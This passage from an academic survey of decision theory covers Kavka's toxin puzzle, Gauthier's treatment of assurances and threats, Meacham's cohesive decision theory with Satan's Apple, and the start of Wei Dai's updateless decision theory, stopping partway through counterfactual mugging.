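The test has a more surprising result in a case from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account by morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink.

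The difficulty is that you already know you will have no reason to drink when tomorrow afternoon comes. The contract forbids hypnosis and giving yourself an artificial reason, such as hiring someone to kill you if you do not drink. Kavka also rules out the kind of argument that evidential decision theorists use for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He stipulates that either nobody has received the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers, so drinking is not a sign of having won.

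Kavka concludes that forming the intention will be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. He takes intentions to be dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. You cannot intend something just because intending it would benefit you, any more than you can believe something for that reason.

Gauthier agrees that a rational person cannot intend to do what she expects to be irrational, but he denies that drinking the toxin is irrational. If you form the intention to drink and carry it out, you can expect a million dollars and a day's illness, whereas if you don't form the intention, you can expect neither. The first outcome is better, so you should drink. If you deliberate in this way and know that you do, you can form the intention tonight.

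To support this, Gauthier imagines that you could have yourself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, a miserable night followed by a day's illness would be worth enduring for $1,000,000. Deciding to drink, and then drinking, gets the same money without the miserable night. Opponents will agree that the decision is rational but deny that the drinking is. Gauthier replies that they leave a rational agent having to outwit its own rationality, and says he finds it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

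Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects this solution because it fails to rule out rational irrationality. Forming the intention earns the money, while drinking the toxin earns nothing and causes a day of pain, so the reason for forming the intention does not obviously make drinking rational. Levy allows that the earlier intention could be a backward-looking reason to drink. But if that reason is based on the person's overall interest, avoiding the pain now serves that interest better.

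This comparison holds the money fixed. Gauthier compares whole courses of action, and he would point out that nobody can choose tonight a course that combines sincerely intending to drink with not drinking. The same disagreement arises over transparent Newcomb.

### A threat to stop maintaining the lane

The proposal gives a different result for threats. In another of Gauthier's farming stories, a lane runs from the public road past Ann's farm to Ben's, and they share the maintenance of the stretch they both use. Ben proposes to stop helping because he expects Ann to maintain it anyway for her own use. Ann threatens to let the lane decay if he stops. Suppose shared maintenance is worth 8 to her, maintaining the lane alone is worth 5, and a ruined lane is worth 2.

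If Ben defies the threat, the only act compatible with Ann's having made it sincerely is to let the lane decay, so her first expectation is 2. Without the threat, Ben would have stopped helping and she would have maintained the lane alone, so her second expectation is 5. The threat has proved foolish, and she should not carry it out. Ann can foresee this, so she cannot sincerely make the threat.

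The same is true of nearly all threats, as Gauthier defines them. A threat commits the agent to an act that is worse for it than giving way, so an agent that carries out a failed threat almost always ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat. The exceptions are cases where the agent misjudged how bad the act or giving way would be.

The table compares the cases so far. The dollar figures for the offer again assume that the object is worth $120 to the buyer.

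| Commitment | Result of honouring it | Result of breaking it | Result of making none | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's assurance | 8 | 10 | 5 | honour |
| Offer of $100 | $20 | $120 | $0 | honour |
| Intention to drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | $1,000,000 | $0 | honour |
| Promise to meet before the interview | poor preparation | good preparation | good preparation | break |
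| Ann's threat | 2 | 5 | 5 | break |

An assurance and a threat differ in what the agent learns when the time comes to act. Ann has to return Ben's help only if her assurance has worked, whereas she has to let the lane decay only if her threat has failed.

Gauthier acknowledges that this result undermines his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. In the deterrence example above, retaliation leaves the nation with −150, so it fails the test whether it is compared with −100, the value of an unanswered attack, or with −50, the nation's prospects without a threat.

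### The risky assurance

The test also rules out some assurances that both parties would welcome. Gauthier changes the harvest case so that, after Ben has helped, chance determines Ann's payoff from helping him in return. With probability 0.8 she gets 8, as before, and with probability 0.2 she gets 0. She still gets 10 if she breaks her word and 5 if each harvests alone.

An unconditional assurance looks worthwhile to Ann beforehand, since its expected value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than 5. But suppose she gives it, Ben helps and she is unlucky. Her first expectation is now 0 and her second is 5, so under the test she need not keep her assurance. Because she knows this in advance, she can sincerely assure Ben only that she will return his help if she is lucky.

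That is not enough for Ben. He gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't and 9 if he never helps her. Under the conditional assurance he can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so he declines. Ann gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and Ben gets 9 instead of 10.

The same problem arises whenever the probability *p* that Ann is lucky is between 0.625 and 0.9, not only when it is 0.8. In that range, both farmers would gain from an assurance that Ann cannot give. An unconditional assurance is worth 8*p* to her, which is better than harvesting alone when *p* is above 0.625. Ben accepts a conditional assurance only if 10*p* exceeds 9, so *p* must be above 0.9.

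Honouring the assurance whether or not she is lucky is better for Ann *ex ante* than having no agreement. The two-expectation test does not follow this *ex ante* evaluation, because both expectations are based on what she knows when she acts. Gauthier now rejects his earlier rule that it is rational to honour any commitment that was rational to make, because it would require agents to ignore their discovery that a commitment has made their lives worse.

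Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that risky assurances face the same difficulty that Gauthier noticed for threats, and considers a remedy, the Chance Benefit Thesis, which holds that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. Ann could then say that the agreement gave her something of value, an 80% chance of 8, even though she was unlucky. But a failed threat also gave its maker a chance of success, so the remedy might make it rational to carry out threats as well.

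In a footnote, Gauthier mentions a stranger case, in which the test releases an agent because of an accident. Suppose the cost of helping is certain, but Ben's cart accidentally does 4 units of damage to Ann's barn while he is helping her. She ends up with 4 if she helps him in return, compared with 5 if they had never made an agreement. The test therefore releases her, even though his help was worth more to her than returning it would cost. Gauthier suspects that the solution lies in more general commitments, which he calls policies.

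### Policies of threatening

Gauthier uses "policy" here to mean a general plan to give assurances or make threats in certain kinds of situation and to carry them out. Adopting a policy can restrict later choices just as a single assurance does. For example, a firm that sincerely adopts a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices must intend to retaliate, so holding back would be incompatible with the policy.

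This changes the second expectation. The firm now has to compare its position with how it would have done without the policy, rather than without this particular threat. Suppose Ann makes ten threats like the one about the lane, and nine succeed. Each success gives her 8 instead of 5, a gain of 3, and carrying out the failed threat gives her 2 instead of 5, a loss of 3. She is 24 units better off than she would have been without the policy, so carrying out the failed threat is rational, though it would have been irrational if she had made that threat on its own.

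Policies can help with risky assurances too. If Ann gives ten unconditional assurances of the kind described above and is lucky eight times, she gains 3 on each of the eight and loses 5 on each of the other two. The policy leaves her 14 units ahead, even though she honours the two unlucky assurances.

But a policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. Suppose that Ann could make one more threat, with a gain of 3 if it succeeds and a loss of 1,000 if it fails and she carries it out. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the threat has an expected value of about 2, but she still cannot sincerely make it. If it failed, she would lose far more by carrying it out than the 24 units she gains from the rest of the policy. She would then be worse off than if she had never adopted any policy of threatening, so she would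 not carry it out.

Gauthier therefore allows deterrence only where the benefits of the whole policy make up for what the threatener loses by carrying out a threat that failed to deter. He adds that threats may have no place among fully rational people, whose best response to anyone who makes threats may be a policy of resistance.

Parfit objects to Gauthier's earlier theory with a case about resisting threats. You and I are alone on a desert island, and you keep threatening to explode a bomb to make me your slave. My only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats, so I do. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier's theory implied that I should refuse and die, because becoming someone who ignores threats was a good bet.

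Parfit notes that Gauthier had since moved to a weaker view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. This view seems to handle the coconut case, so Parfit adds to the case that I would have died some time ago if I had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has then benefited me overall, even if it kills me today, so the weaker view also implies that I should refuse.

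Parfit was answering a different paper by Gauthier, but his example also tests the two-expectation procedure. An apocalyptic threat fails because the loss from carrying it out exceeds everything the policy has gained. But if the policy has already saved the agent's life, even death may not outweigh those gains. In another version, a rescue party has just landed, so the agent would soon be free if it gave up the coconut. Gauthier could answer that version, since he allows an agent to reconsider when circumstances differ significantly from what it had reasonably expected. Without such a change, he would have to accept that past benefits can make it rational to die for a coconut.

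### MacIntosh's criticism

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) argues that the revised theory fails even for ordinary assurances. Once Ben has helped, Ann's best intention is to let him harvest alone, and Ben can foresee this. Vorobej and MacIntosh had raised the same objection to Gauthier's first proposal.

Gauthier has a better defence this time. A new intention to abandon Ben is incompatible with the assurance Ann has already given, and she cannot now change the fact that she gave it. The first expectation is still 8 and the second still 5, so switching fails the test. MacIntosh reports that Gauthier also replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know its commitments were empty.

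Once Ben has helped, act selection would serve Ann better than the test, by 10 to 8, so Gauthier must explain why she should keep using the test. He ranks deliberative procedures by how well they make the agent's life go, and over Ann's whole life the test does better, by 8 to 5. His defence succeeds only if Ann should still judge procedures over her whole life after Ben has helped. MacIntosh denies this, because Ann's desires have not changed and she can still use them to reevaluate her intentions.

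MacIntosh also questions the distinction between assurances and threats. Both require the agent to do something worse for it than an available alternative, and it is unclear why this is acceptable when Ann returns help but not when a nation retaliates. If the best way of deliberating is the one expected to make life go best, Gauthier's old theory seems superior for deterrence. In the example above, the nation's expected utility is −15 under the old theory and −50 under the new one. MacIntosh suggests that the new theory selects intentions by minimizing the worst possible outcome, while the old one maximizes expected utility.

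That description does not fit the threat policies, which allow an agent to risk losses as long as the policy as a whole can cover them. But Gauthier concedes the main point, that a rational agent is unable to make some apocalyptic threats and unconditional assurances that would benefit it. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who successfully acts on those reasons will do best as judged from every point in time.

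MacIntosh's last objection is that the theory gives conflicting advice. Suppose the nation's leader could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. This would be beneficial because it would reduce the risk of attack, so the theory should recommend it. But the brainwashing would also produce an intention to retaliate, which the theory condemns.

Gauthier could reply that he only denies that a rational agent can *form* such an intention by deliberating. He accepts that it could be rational to be tied to the couch in the toxin case, and MacIntosh agrees that Gauthier's principles permit a device that retaliates automatically. Brainwashing could count as another way of binding oneself. But Gauthier complained that his opponents leave a rational agent having to outwit its own rationality, and this reply leaves his own agent in the same position when it comes to apocalyptic threats.

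MacIntosh still prefers to let the agent's desires change before it makes the threat, and holds that a fully rational agent's desires would adjust automatically, much as its beliefs adjust to new evidence. However, a nation that retaliates still gets −150 when the outcome is measured by its original desires.

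## Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham devised cohesive decision theory as part of a reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003). Binding means irrevocably committing oneself now to a later course of action. In some cases act selection leads to disaster, but only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham disagreed with the paper's claim that such disasters are no reason to reject act selection.

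### Satan's Apple

In the central case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. God will expel Eve from the Garden of Eden if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces. Meacham adds utilities to the story, giving each piece Eve eats a utility equal to its fraction of the apple and expulsion a utility of −10.

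| Pieces Eve takes | Utility |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| the first three | 0.875 |
| the first ten | 0.999 |
| all of them | 1 − 10 = −9 |

Suppose Eve is certain that what she does with one piece has no bearing on what she does with the others. If she will take only finitely many of the others, taking the first piece gains her 1/2 and she stays in the Garden. If she will take infinitely many, God will expel her whatever she does with the first piece, and taking it still gains her 1/2. Act selection therefore recommends taking it, whether she follows CDT or EDT. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so Eve takes them all and ends up with −9, as she can foresee from the start.

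Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece. Making a plan does not help her. She may resolve to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers the next one, taking it will still be better than refusing it.

To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers. Each sits in a separate cubicle, decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, and whatever they decide, Eve does better with piece 37 than without it. Every adviser therefore gives good advice, even though their combined advice gets Eve expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues also decline to add a rule that would condemn the whole sequence of choices. They hold that an agent who makes each decision rationally, one at a time, has done nothing wrong.

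Eve could solve her problem by binding herself, at the first offer, to take the first million pieces and no others. There is no best number to commit to, since one more piece would always be slightly better, but any large finite number is worth almost 1. The commitment would have to be extremely firm. If Eve still had a one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, independently of the rest, she would be practically certain to accept infinitely many.

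*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* draws a more worrying lesson from the case by comparing Eve to someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such preferences are a standard example of irrationality because they expose a person to a money pump, a series of attractive trades that ends in a loss. Eve is also open to a money pump, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

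### The Binding Principle

Meacham attributes the Binding Principle to Arntzenius and colleagues, who confirmed in correspondence that it represents their position. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Meacham interprets an agent's ability to bind itself as a set of extra options. Whenever the agent has a choice to make, it also has a binding act for each strategy it might follow from then on. Each binding act leads directly to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. Meacham doesn't interpret binding as the willpower to always carry out one's plans, because an agent who always follows act selection would plan to do what act selection recommends, and willpower would not change the outcome.

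### "Why ain'cha rich?"

If the Binding Principle were true, it would change the balance between CDT and EDT. With the 99% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT can expect $990,000 and an agent who follows CDT can expect $11,000. Both sides accept these averages. Supporters of EDT therefore ask why followers of CDT aren't rich if they are so smart. Meacham thinks that if people who use one theory generally end up richer than people who use another, that is at least an initial reason to favour the first.

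Defenders of CDT usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, so irrational people unsurprisingly do well. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, adds that the predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and so does not reward irrationality as such.

According to Greene, the disagreement arises because one side compares acts while holding the contents of the box fixed, and the other compares whole decision theories, where the prediction varies with the theory the agent uses.

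A more ambitious way to defend CDT is to look for cases in which followers of EDT also end up poor. Transparent Newcomb is one, since followers of EDT take both boxes there and usually get $1,000. In another, which Arntzenius published in 2008, the Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. The agent must bet on one team in every game.

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value per game |
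|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the agent will win or lose it. If she announces a win, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays $1. If she announces a loss, EDT still recommends the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 and a losing bet on the Yankees costs $2. A follower of EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. According to Arntzenius and Meacham, a follower of CDT ignores the announcements, because they concern nothing the bet could affect. Such an agent always bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7.

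The CDT half of this comparison is less secure than it looks, because the announcement leaves the odds on the game at 90% only if the agent considers itself equally likely to make either bet. If it is already sure that it will back the Yankees and then hears that it will lose, it can infer that the Red Sox will win. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain'cha rich?’* (2012) argues that the example is subtly incoherent, in a way that undermines its use against EDT.

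If the example works, the two cases together show that followers of EDT are not generally richer. But under the Binding Principle, neither case would count against EDT, because its followers would do badly only when they could not bind themselves. If they could, they would commit to taking one box before seeing the contents, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing any announcement.

The Binding Principle doesn't help CDT in the original Newcomb problem if the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does, including binding itself, can then affect the prediction, so a follower of CDT still takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Once the Binding Principle is adopted, the argument from riches counts only against CDT.

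Meacham considers another attempt to use the argument from riches against EDT. In this case, an agent's first credences already include the contents of both transparent boxes. The agent has no earlier chance to bind itself, so under EDT it takes both boxes and ends up poor. Meacham replies that this agent never expected one-boxing to make it rich. The argument has force only when an agent expects in advance that a choice will leave it richer and then chooses differently.

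### Rules that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. One can therefore use a rule to choose which rule to adopt. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, relative to a set of credences and utilities, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

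Nobody should expect a rule to pass this test in all circumstances. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will forget this before she can bet, would rather follow a strategy of always betting on heads than trust her later judgement. Someone who cares about happiness but expects to care only about money in future has a similar reason to distrust her later choices. Meacham excludes such cases by considering only agents who expect to update by conditional probability, keep the same utilities and almost certainly stick to the rule.

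Even for these agents, both theories sometimes fail. In transparent Newcomb, EDT ranks the strategy of always taking one box above the strategy that EDT's followers carry out. In Satan's Apple, CDT ranks taking the first 100 pieces, which is worth almost 1, above following CDT, which is worth −9. Agents who could bind themselves would commit to the better strategy, so the Binding Principle would also excuse these failures.

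### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham compares the Binding Principle to an earlier defence of CDT, which concerned a problem called Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already written down one of the two cities on the basis of a highly reliable prediction, and the man will die if he is in that city. Once he decides on either city, he has reason to think that Death will be there, so under CDT the other city looks better.

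In a version suggested by Reed Richter, this instability affects the man's behaviour. He is in the desert, an hour's walk from each city, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside when night falls in five hours. After a few steps towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. He can foresee that he will spend four hours walking back and forth, tired and thirsty, before he heads for the nearer city.

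Some defenders of CDT pointed out that the instability tends to disappear if the man can use mixed acts, which leave the choice to chance, such as flipping a coin to choose a city. They could then say that the problem arises because he can't randomize, not because CDT is flawed.

Meacham answers that a man with a coin faces a different decision problem. The coin helps only if Death cannot predict how it will land, in which case it raises the man's chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%. Such a coin would be useful, as would knowing everything, but people want to know what to do without either. A theory's bad advice to a man without a coin can't be defended on the grounds that the advice would be good if he had one.

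The same applies to binding. Binding acts give Eve options she otherwise lacks, so the good result when these acts are available does not excuse the bad result when they are not.

Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a bad result is not a fault in any particular decision rule if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. But this doesn't protect act selection, because some rules do avoid the disasters without binding. The theories of Gauthier and McClennen are examples, as is Michael Bratman's account of planning, and Meacham constructs another.

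Greene agrees that Eve faces a different problem if she has binding acts, and sees no puzzle for anyone who cares only about what each act causes. Such a person should just grant that Eve is heading for disaster, because Satan's offers are designed so that each step towards it is the best option available.

Arntzenius and colleagues could accept this description. Any rule that keeps Eve in the Garden must at some point have her refuse a piece that would have left her better off whatever else she did. The existence of such a rule shows that she could avoid the disaster, but not that refusing is rational. Meacham concludes only that the disasters count against act selection, which might still turn out to be the most plausible theory once everything else is weighed.

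### The cohesive rule

For Meacham, a decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns to every possible decision problem one of the acts available in it. It is a policy for the agent's whole life and for every other life it might have had.

Cohesive decision theory ranks comprehensive strategies by their cohesive expected utility:

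CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*)

The sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. *CS* is the claim that the agent acts in accordance with the strategy, and *ic* and *iu* are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act that strategy assigns to its present decision problem. It does what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, even if it never made a plan or commitment.

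The colon in *ic*(*w* : *CS*) can be read in two ways. In the evidential version, the expression is the initial credence in *w* conditional on *CS*, and in the causal version it is the initial credence in *w* imaged on *CS*. Imaging moves the credence in each world where the agent does not follow the strategy to the most similar worlds where the agent does.

This formula replaces the act in the ordinary expected utility formula with a strategy, and replaces current credences and utilities with initial ones.

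The agent still uses what it has learned, because its current credences are part of each decision problem and so help determine which act the strategy prescribes. In the umbrella example without the meddling neighbour, the walker's best strategy assigns "take the umbrella" to the problem in which her credence in rain is 0.75, and "leave it" to the problem in which her credence is 0.10. She uses her initial credences to choose the strategy and her current credences to identify which of its instructions applies. However, evidence can affect the act only through the decision problem. If two situations involve the same credences, utilities and available acts, every comprehensive strategy prescribes the same act in both.

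### The rule applied to transparent Newcomb

The evidential version recommends one-boxing in transparent Newcomb. The table uses Meacham's version of the problem, in which the predictor leaves box B empty for agents who would make either prediction come true. The predictor is now 99% accurate about agents who would do the same thing whatever they saw.

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Credence that B is full, given the strategy | CoEU |
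|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 0.99 | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| one box | both boxes | 0 | $1,000 |

These figures assume that the agent will face the problem. A comprehensive strategy also covers other problems, but if they are unconnected with this one, they do not affect the ranking of the three rows.

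The best strategy is to take only box B, whatever it contains. Once the agent sees $1,000,000 in box B, EDT favours taking both boxes. The cohesive agent still takes only box B, because it ranks strategies using its initial credences, according to which one-boxers are very likely to find the box full.

One time in a hundred, the predictor makes a mistake and the agent sees an empty box. The strategy still prescribes taking only that box, so the agent leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. In the standard version of the problem, the best strategy would be to take both boxes on seeing an empty one.

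### Current utilities and uncertain beginnings

The first formula depends on facts about the agent's past, namely what it originally believed and valued. Meacham therefore offers a second version that depends only on the agent's present state:

CoEU₂(*CS*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) Σⱼ *ic*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : *CS*) × *u*(*w*ⱼ)

Here the agent may be unsure what its initial credences were. It evaluates each strategy using every set of initial credences *ic*ᵢ it might have had, then averages the results, weighting each by its current credence *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) that it started with that set.

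Suppose the agent in transparent Newcomb is unsure what its initial credences were. It has credence 0.7 that, according to them, the predictor was 99% accurate, and credence 0.3 that, according to them, she was guessing, with a 50% chance of being right. Always taking one box is then worth 0.7 × $990,000 + 0.3 × $500,000 = $843,000. Always taking both is worth 0.7 × $11,000 + 0.3 × $501,000 = $158,000.

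This version also uses current utilities, which makes a difference to someone whose values change, such as the person in the earlier example who starts out caring about happiness and later cares only about money. The first formula ranks strategies by her initial utilities, so under it she should go on promoting happiness for the rest of her life. Under the second, she should pursue money once she values it instead.

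Both versions coordinate what one agent does at different times. Meacham also sketches a version that coordinates different agents. A global comprehensive strategy (*GCS*) assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent, and its value is

GCoEU(*GCS*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*oup*ᵢ) Σⱼ *oup*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : *GCS*) × *u*(*w*ⱼ).

This formula replaces the agent's own initial credences with *oup*, an objective ur-prior. An ur-prior is the set of credences an agent ought to have with no evidence, and an objective one is the same for everyone. Each agent finds the best global strategy and carries out its own part of it.

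Suppose two friends in separate rooms must each press a red or a green button. Each gets 10 if both press red, 1 if both press green, and 0 otherwise. Under act selection, each should press green if she expects the other to, so they may end up with 1 each. Under the best global strategy, both press red. This approach resembles Sugden's suggestion that players should ask what they ought to do together.

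The global version does not, however, produce cooperation in Gauthier's Prisoner's Dilemma, because the formula uses the utilities of the agent who is choosing. Each player ranks highest the global strategy on which she defects and the other cooperates, which gives her 1. If each carries out her own part of the strategy she ranks highest, both defect and get 1/3. The friends can coordinate because they want the same outcome, whereas the players in the Dilemma have different aims even with a shared ur-prior.

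### What the rule costs

Meacham acknowledges that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results of its own. The evidential versions prescribe one-boxing when the agent can see what is in both boxes.

Another result concerns a drinker who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but thinks there is an 80% chance that she will give in to temptation and drink if she goes. Suppose an evening at the bar without drinking is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6, and an evening of drinking −20. Under act selection, the expected value of going is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, so she should stay at home.

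Cohesive decision theory recommends going to the bar. The strategy "go and don't drink" is worth 10 because the formula values each strategy on the supposition that she follows it, so her 80% chance of failing to follow it does not affect the result.

A defender could say that the harm comes from breaking the rule, since the rule also tells her not to drink once she is there. But Meacham rejected a similar defence of CDT, which protects it from instability by applying it only to agents who have mixed acts. Meacham objected that people want to know how agents like themselves should act. The drinker is like them, since she might not do what she has decided to do.

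In Satan's Apple, the theory gives Eve only limited help. No strategy is best, because taking one more piece is always a slight improvement. In such cases Meacham permits any option that comes within a tiny margin of the upper limit, which is 1 here. Suppose the margin is 1/1,000. Each of the first nine pieces is larger than that, so every permitted strategy includes them. From the tenth piece on, some permitted strategies include the piece and others leave it out, so Eve may take it or refuse it. She could therefore take every piece without making a choice the theory forbids, although no permitted strategy includes all of them.

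Meacham claims only that cohesive decision theory does not *require* Eve to bring about her own expulsion. That is enough for the argument against the Binding Principle, since act selection does require her to. The theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman go further and oblige Eve to stop where she had planned or committed to stopping.

### A counterexample with a life of its own

Meacham introduces cohesive decision theory as a counterexample to the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves. The global version and most of the discussion of what the theory involves are in one long footnote, which Meacham begins by remarking that the theory is also of independent interest. Meacham does not conclude that the theory is correct.

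Later authors have treated cohesive decision theory as a theory in its own right. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) use it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* to show that one-boxing need not come from what David Lewis called an irrational policy of managing the news. A cohesive agent takes one box because this fits a plan it would have wanted beforehand, not because one-boxing would be good news.

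They offer a different case to show where EDT goes wrong. John's captors flip a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or a green light. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

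John sees a red light and does not know which round it is. If he doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 0.9. If he pays, this may be the second round, where he rigged the red light himself and it means nothing, so his credence is lower. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the money cannot affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein note that this calculation depends on a disputed view of how people should update when they may have lost their memory.

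Even the evidential version of cohesive decision theory recommends keeping the money. Given John's credences before he saw any light, the chance of torture is 0.5 whether or not he follows a strategy of paying, and that strategy costs him $1.09 on average.

Much of the criticism concerns the initial credences. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why they should guide a rational agent. Greene doubts that anyone could specify them precisely enough for the causal version to give a definite answer in Newcomb's problem.

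## Dai's updateless decision theory

Wei Dai arrived at a rule much like Meacham's by asking how to program a machine that makes decisions. Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Forum members had been discussing cases where CDT and EDT do badly, and Eliezer Yudkowsky was working on an alternative he had not yet published. Dai combined ideas from these discussions with some new ones, and the result became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT.

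### Choosing the output of a program

Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, *S*, and to an input, *X*, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output string, *Y*. It can't choose *Y* by running *S*, because the question is what *S* should be.

The algorithm compares possible outputs by working out what would follow if *S* returned each of them on input *X*. If *S* returns *Y*, the most immediate consequence is that every program that runs *S* on *X* receives *Y*, which may change how the rest of that program runs. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains *S*. If the universe runs *S* on *X* in two places, perhaps because someone copied the machine, both get the same output. The output also has consequences for programs that are only logically related to *S*,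 such as a predictor's accurate model of it.

In Dai's theory, the agent has a list of world-programs, *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on, any of which might be its universe. It has a utility function over execution histories, which are complete records of how the programs run. It also has what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", which estimates how the programs would run if *S* returned a given output. The agent needs estimates because it can know a program's code without being able to work out everything the program will do.

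McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula:

EU_X(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over every combination *E* of execution histories, one for each world-program. *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would run as *E* describes if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. *U*(*E*) is the utility of that combination. The algorithm returns the output *Y* with the highest sum.

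The prior comes from the agent's preferences. If what the agent wants in one world-program does not depend on what happens in the others, its preferences amount to a probability for each program and a utility function for how that program runs. These probabilities are the prior. If they are 0.7 for *P*₁ and 0.3 for *P*₂, an output that gains 10 units of utility in *P*₁ and loses 20 in *P*₂ is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

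Some preferences do not divide up in this way. For example, an agent might want at least one of two worlds to contain life, so that life in the second adds no value if the first already has it. Dai therefore defines utility over all execution histories together, and treats the version with a separate prior as a special case.

Dai leaves open the large problems of how the mathematical intuition should work and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Dai suggests that, by default, the agent should care about every mathematical structure, since all of them might exist physically, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. In a later comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai points out that the 2009 post was explicit about its metaphysical assumptions.

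### Deciding without updating

Dai's agent does not revise its prior when it receives the input *X*. It uses *X* only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. An agent that updates would set the probability of every world-program that conflicts with *X* to 0 and scale up the rest, whereas Dai's agent keeps them all in the sum. It can still ignore a program that never runs *S* on *X* and does not depend on what *S* would return on *X*, because such a program adds the same amount to the total for every output.

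In ordinary cases the agent therefore acts as if it had updated. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders.

Suppose the first ball is red. The AI's next prediction matters only in the orders that begin with red, which are half of the total, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red as well. If the AI states a probability *q*, its prediction adds

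1/2 × [4/9 × log *q* + 5/9 × log(1 − *q*)]

to its expected score. The best value of *q* is 4/9, which is also what conditional probability gives. Updating would only remove the factor of 1/2, which, like the weights in the umbrella example, does not affect the best choice.

### Counterfactual mugging

The results differ when a world-program never runs *S* on *X* but still depends on what *S* would return on *X*. Vladimir Nesov had described such a case earlier that year in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. It explains that on heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

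Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

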